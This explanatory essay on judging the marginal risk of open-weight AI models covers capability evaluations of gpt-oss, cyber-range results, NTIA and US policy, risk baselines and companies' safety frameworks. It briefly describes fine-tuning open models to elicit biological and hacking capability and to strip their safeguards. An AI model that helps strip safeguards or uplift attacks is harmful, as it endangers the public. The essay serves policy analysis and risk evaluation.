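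| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | About level | Roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline on the long written answers but below it on debugging protocols. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

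OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, but one design choice probably made that model look worse by comparison. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other open models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses could have biased the results in either direction. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, some results were noisy, and SecureBio's tests did not cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. The study also compared models with one another and with human experts, but did not measure how much a model's help improves what people can do.

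Developers of later open models have reported similar comparisons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, an open model for programming, scored at or below comparable open models on chemistry and biology. Its developers therefore judged that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with a dozen open models and rates its effect on biological, chemical and cyber risk as "Limited". Beam's developers asked it each biology knowledge question only once, without tools, which probably understates what a determined user could get from the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the harder test OpenAI used, which judges an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning.

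Even with better testing, comparing a new model only with other open models can miss a gradual rise in risk. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small increases in capability could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out. They therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. They added that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the level OpenAI classes as "High", at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

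### Automated searches for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues had more evidence to draw on in computer security, because attackers and defenders have automated the search for software flaws for decades. Attackers already had fuzzers and free toolkits such as Metasploit. Defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw did not expose everything. An open model that could spot flaws in code was an addition to the many tools already available.

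In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for software flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Open models also did not seem much riskier than closed ones. When Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code containing a recently disclosed flaw, both found it. Monitoring would not easily catch such a request, since a programmer checking their own code asks the same question as an attacker. Defenders had better access than attackers to the systems they were protecting, and were already using language models to improve fuzzers and explain suspicious files.

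The verdict of low marginal risk depended on three stated assumptions:

- Defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools for finding flaws.
- They would invest in using them.
- The balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

Kapoor and colleagues considered malware a separate threat, to which this verdict does not apply. They reviewed a warning by Seger and colleagues (2023) that open models could help people write malicious software, and found it incomplete. Seger and colleagues described the threat only in broad terms, without identifying the attackers or saying how common such attacks already were. They did not show that open models had contributed to any incident, or compare them with closed models or information on the internet. They discussed paying people to report flaws, but not using language models for defence.

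### The assumptions in late 2026

Closed models have improved at hacking far faster than the 2024 analysis allowed for. UK AISI found that models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and by 2025 had begun to complete tasks that normally take ten years' experience. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into.

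The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do with a closed model but anyone can do with an open one. However, published results for open models are far weaker. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking in 2025, it scored below o3 on every test and solved none of the simulated networks without hints. They compared it only with o3, so the study does not show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than other open models.

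For now, the best tools are closed, and their developers can give them to defenders first. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. This supports the first assumption, but the defenders' advantage is temporary. Zhang also cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by six months to a year. That lag may not apply to hacking, but if it does, an open model could match the December results in 2027.

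It is less clear whether defenders will use the time well, though they are finding more flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported more than 100,000 by mid-November, a surge that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year.

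Smaller projects may be struggling to keep up. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) described VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would invest in better tools, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

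The evidence on the third assumption is mixed. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so there has been no sudden shift towards attack. But the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many. The Tsinghua thesis cites early polling of experts that suggests the balance may favour attackers in the short term, partly because AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust inside the systems most worth protecting.

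Kapoor and colleagues' statement that they knew of no malicious use is also out of date. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) notes that observers have now seen the first real cases of AI misuse in cyberattacks, though it does not attribute them to open models in particular. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned some open models specifically for malicious tasks and thousands of others to disable their safeguards. This shows that some people want such models, but not how many attacks the models have enabled that would not have been possible with a closed model or an ordinary hacking toolkit.

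## How governments and AI developers have used marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and 19 other signatories argued for using marginal risk in a submission to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on 27 March 2024, a month after the paper appeared (Stanford HAI, 2024). They wanted federal agencies to carry out marginal-risk assessments, fund research on them and consider marginal risk when buying AI systems.

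### What NTIA decided

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) followed in July, after 332 public comments. NTIA assessed marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, and counted only those that met three conditions:

- They are greater for open models than for closed ones.
- They are greater than those of other technology, such as search engines, and of AI models too small for the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights).
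- They come from future open models, over and above those already released.

NTIA's test is stricter than the paper's because a risk has to exceed every baseline at once, while the paper lets an analyst choose one baseline and state it. NTIA also noted that many image and video generators need no more than 10 billion parameters, so applying its size condition literally would exclude much of the harm from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which the paper had judged considerable.

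NTIA warned against using marginal risk to justify distributing an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. It said the government should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor specific risks, set thresholds for each, and consider intervening if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open model, so NTIA also recommended tracking the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to match a new capability of the leading closed models.

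NTIA said that no current model, open or closed, helped people with biological or other weapons of mass destruction more than information already on the internet did. The small trials available at the time could not support such a firm claim. NTIA was more cautious about future models, especially any that reasoned better or that developers trained on confidential data. It also discussed biological design tools, which can design new proteins or DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told NTIA about one such tool, Evo, which someone fine-tuned on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans less than a month after its release. The Center argued that developers who leave a dangerous capability out of an open model can't be sure that others won't add it.

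NTIA called the marginal risk from cyberattacks unclear. It thought phishing and other ways of tricking people might be the biggest near-term concern, and it doubted that hackers would always replace tools that already worked. Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk low only for automated searches for software flaws, and NTIA did not extend that conclusion to cyber risk in general.

### How much NTIA took from the paper

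NTIA cited the paper in a footnote on its choice of method, along with 17 public comments that used the term "marginal risk" or a similar one. The commenters included Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

The paper and its co-authors helped to spread the vocabulary of marginal risk. The Johns Hopkins comment credits Kapoor, and several of the organisations that used the idea, including Meta and GitHub, employed co-authors of the paper. NTIA also quotes a passage from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group that matches the Stanford submission word for word.

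NTIA might well have recommended monitoring even if the paper had never appeared. NTIA's call for comments had already cited the December 2023 brief, which contained the same idea, and commenters such as GitHub and Databricks opposed restrictions on open weights anyway.

In October 2024, Bommasani and colleagues published an article in *Science* with the same title as that brief. They argued that most regulatory proposals do not mention open models but may still burden them more than closed ones. The liability rules that the brief had criticised are one example.

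The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. The consensus did not specify what a new model should be compared with.

### Policy on open models in late 2026

President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report in January 2025, and Congress has not since replaced the order with binding rules for advanced models. AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

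Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For an open model, the power to block would be useful mainly before release.

On 1 September, Congress also advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, described the bill as a sign of anxiety about China's progress.

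Two House committees express that anxiety explicitly in a report, which the House Select Committee on China announced on 20 November 2026 under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. The Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, had investigated the use of Chinese open models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. A model may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models' capabilities, and worry that licences will become more expensive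 once customers depend on the Chinese models.

Most of these concerns are outside the marginal-risk framework. Kapoor and colleagues asked what a malicious user could do with a model, whereas the committees worry about the developer and the government behind it. Openness may even reduce one of these risks, since a company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers does not have to send its data to China.

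The report's warning about hacking does fit the framework. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most capable open model so far for cyber tasks. This suggests that the model is much stronger than gpt-oss was in 2025, although the comparison with Mythos comes from one of Zhipu's competitors.

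The committees also cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Kapoor and colleagues could not find an incident of this kind in early 2024, but this one does not show that the attacker would have failed with other tools.

The report makes 12 recommendations, including building up American open models, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These measures mostly affect which models Americans use, and would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights.

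The EU has more binding law. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts most open-source foundation models from some documentation duties, but not those it classifies as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. Since December 2026, EU law has also targeted one kind of misuse by banning nudification apps.

### Choosing a baseline

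A model's marginal risk can depend heavily on the baseline, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a certain kind of attack would happen 100 times a year without AI. Closed models raise the figure to 130, and existing open models raise it to 140. A developer then releases a new open model, and the figure rises to 142.

| Baseline | Attacks a year at the baseline | Increase to 142 |
|---|---:|---:|
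| No AI | 100 | 42 |
| Closed models only | 130 | 12 |
| Closed and existing open models | 140 | 2 |

The developer can truthfully report an increase of 42, 12 or 2 attacks, depending on the baseline. The two larger figures include the effects of earlier models, while the smallest is the number of attacks the developer could prevent by withholding this model.

Suppose ten more developers each release a model that adds two attacks. The total rises to 162, which is 62 more than without AI. All ten models would still pass a rule that required each to add fewer than five attacks.

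Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that risk can accumulate in this way. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that AI developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. They want developers to state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

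The problem is worse for open models because the risk they add to the total is permanent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore opposes approving an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. It recommends comparing each release with what people can do without AI as well as with other models.

There are still good reasons to use a current baseline. NTIA reasoned that a restriction can do little about weights people already have, so a decision to restrict future models should depend on what those models would add. In the invented example, blocking the new release would prevent two attacks, not 42. A pre-AI baseline would also hold the newest developer responsible for risk that earlier developers added. A developer that withheld a useful model because of the total risk would lose the model's benefits, while the other models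 would remain available.

Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to measure the increase in risk from either existing models or a fixed year, provided they state which baseline they used. It is probably best to report both. Comparison with existing models is the better guide to a single release, while comparison with a fixed year shows whether the total risk is becoming intolerable. Absolute risk, which OpenAI's researchers also wanted developers to consider, is harder to measure, particularly for catastrophes that have never happened.

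*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favors marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, but says the increase should be stated in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill far more people. Similarly, an increase from 140 attacks to 142 is only 1.4%, but it would still be serious if each attack could kill thousands of people.

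### Companies that measure against competitors

AI companies have also used marginal risk to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 13 organisations' safety frameworks as they stood in October 2025. At least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

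OpenAI's provision was the most detailed. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements in a similar situation and would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind said it might apply weaker security to a model whose capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

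Microsoft measured how much capability a new model added over existing tools, and it counted open models among those tools. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and existing tools, which may include other models.

Meta said a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this means two equally dangerous models could each stay below the threshold because the other existed. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition.

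The companies' reasoning has some merit, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from another model, stricter safeguards on a company's own model may be very burdensome and protect nobody. But to rely on this argument, a company needs to know that its competitor's model is as capable and as poorly protected as it seems, and competitors often keep that information private. Even then, a would-be attacker might not know about the more dangerous model, might find it harder to use, or might do more damage with both models than with one. Risks such as bad medical advice also grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, whoever makes them.

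Williams and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. They point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about a collective weakening of standards. An open release could make this weakening hard to reverse, because the model released under weaker standards would stay available as a justification.

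According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a company to compare its model with open ones when it decides how well to secure the weights. There is little point in guarding weights closely if criminals can download equivalent ones. It was less clear whether the code allows a company to use the same argument to relax safeguards against harmful behaviour.

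*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes using the comparison differently, to decide how intensively to test a model. Developers would give the most intensive testing, including outside audits, to an open model that surpassed the best closed ones. They would also retest a model after any material change to it or its tools. This approach would not catch a gradual rise in capability among open models that remain below the best closed ones.

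### Who has to produce the evidence

In their submission to NTIA, Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-signatories said that "substantive requirements for foundation model developers should be based on substantial empirical evidence". They argued that anyone who claims open models pose unique risks should have to show how those risks differ from the risks of search engines, Wikipedia, closed models and other sources. They again made an exception for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

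NTIA noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence needed to justify restricting an open model under this standard might come only after its release. By then it would be too late to restrict that model, and the evidence could help only with decisions about later ones.

Requiring proof of safety before every release would have drawbacks too. NTIA pointed out that a ban on releasing weights would prevent researchers from gathering much of the evidence needed to prove safety. A ban would also lose benefits that are as hard to measure in advance as the risks.

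Both positions allow the government to seek evidence of risk instead of waiting for it. The submission supported public funding for risk research and suggested disclosure requirements, which would produce evidence without restricting releases. NTIA wanted audits of leading closed models, compulsory if appropriate, to give early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. A developer can also test an open model before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

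An early warning is useful only if it leaves lawmakers enough time to act. If Zhipu's model did match Mythos Preview within about five months, they would have had less than half a year to notice the danger, agree on a response and put it into effect. Congress has not worked nearly that fast. For the most severe risks, it therefore seems reasonable to act on weaker evidence than the submission required, for instance by mandating tests before release, while keeping the higher standard for outright bans.

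### Defences beyond the model

The submission's signatories thought the best places to stop misuse might be downstream of the weights. They recommended strengthening the likely targets of attacks and improving ways to trace how people use models. Such defences can work against misuse of both open and closed models. NTIA agreed that downstream defences would reduce risk most effectively in many cases, and gave examples such as better phishing filters and controls on the physical materials for weapons.

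Kapoor and Bommasani have since made this preference more central to their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Narayanan announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". Aligning models, or making them behave as intended, is only one of the defences they favour. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to look beyond both alignment and efforts to stop such models from spreading.

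This argument applies even where open models add a lot of risk, whereas in 2024 "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" could cite weak evidence of harm as a reason not to restrict developers. If capable models will spread whatever any one developer does, society needs better defences. Delaying a dangerous release can still be worthwhile, because it gives banks, hospitals and software maintainers time to put those defences in place.
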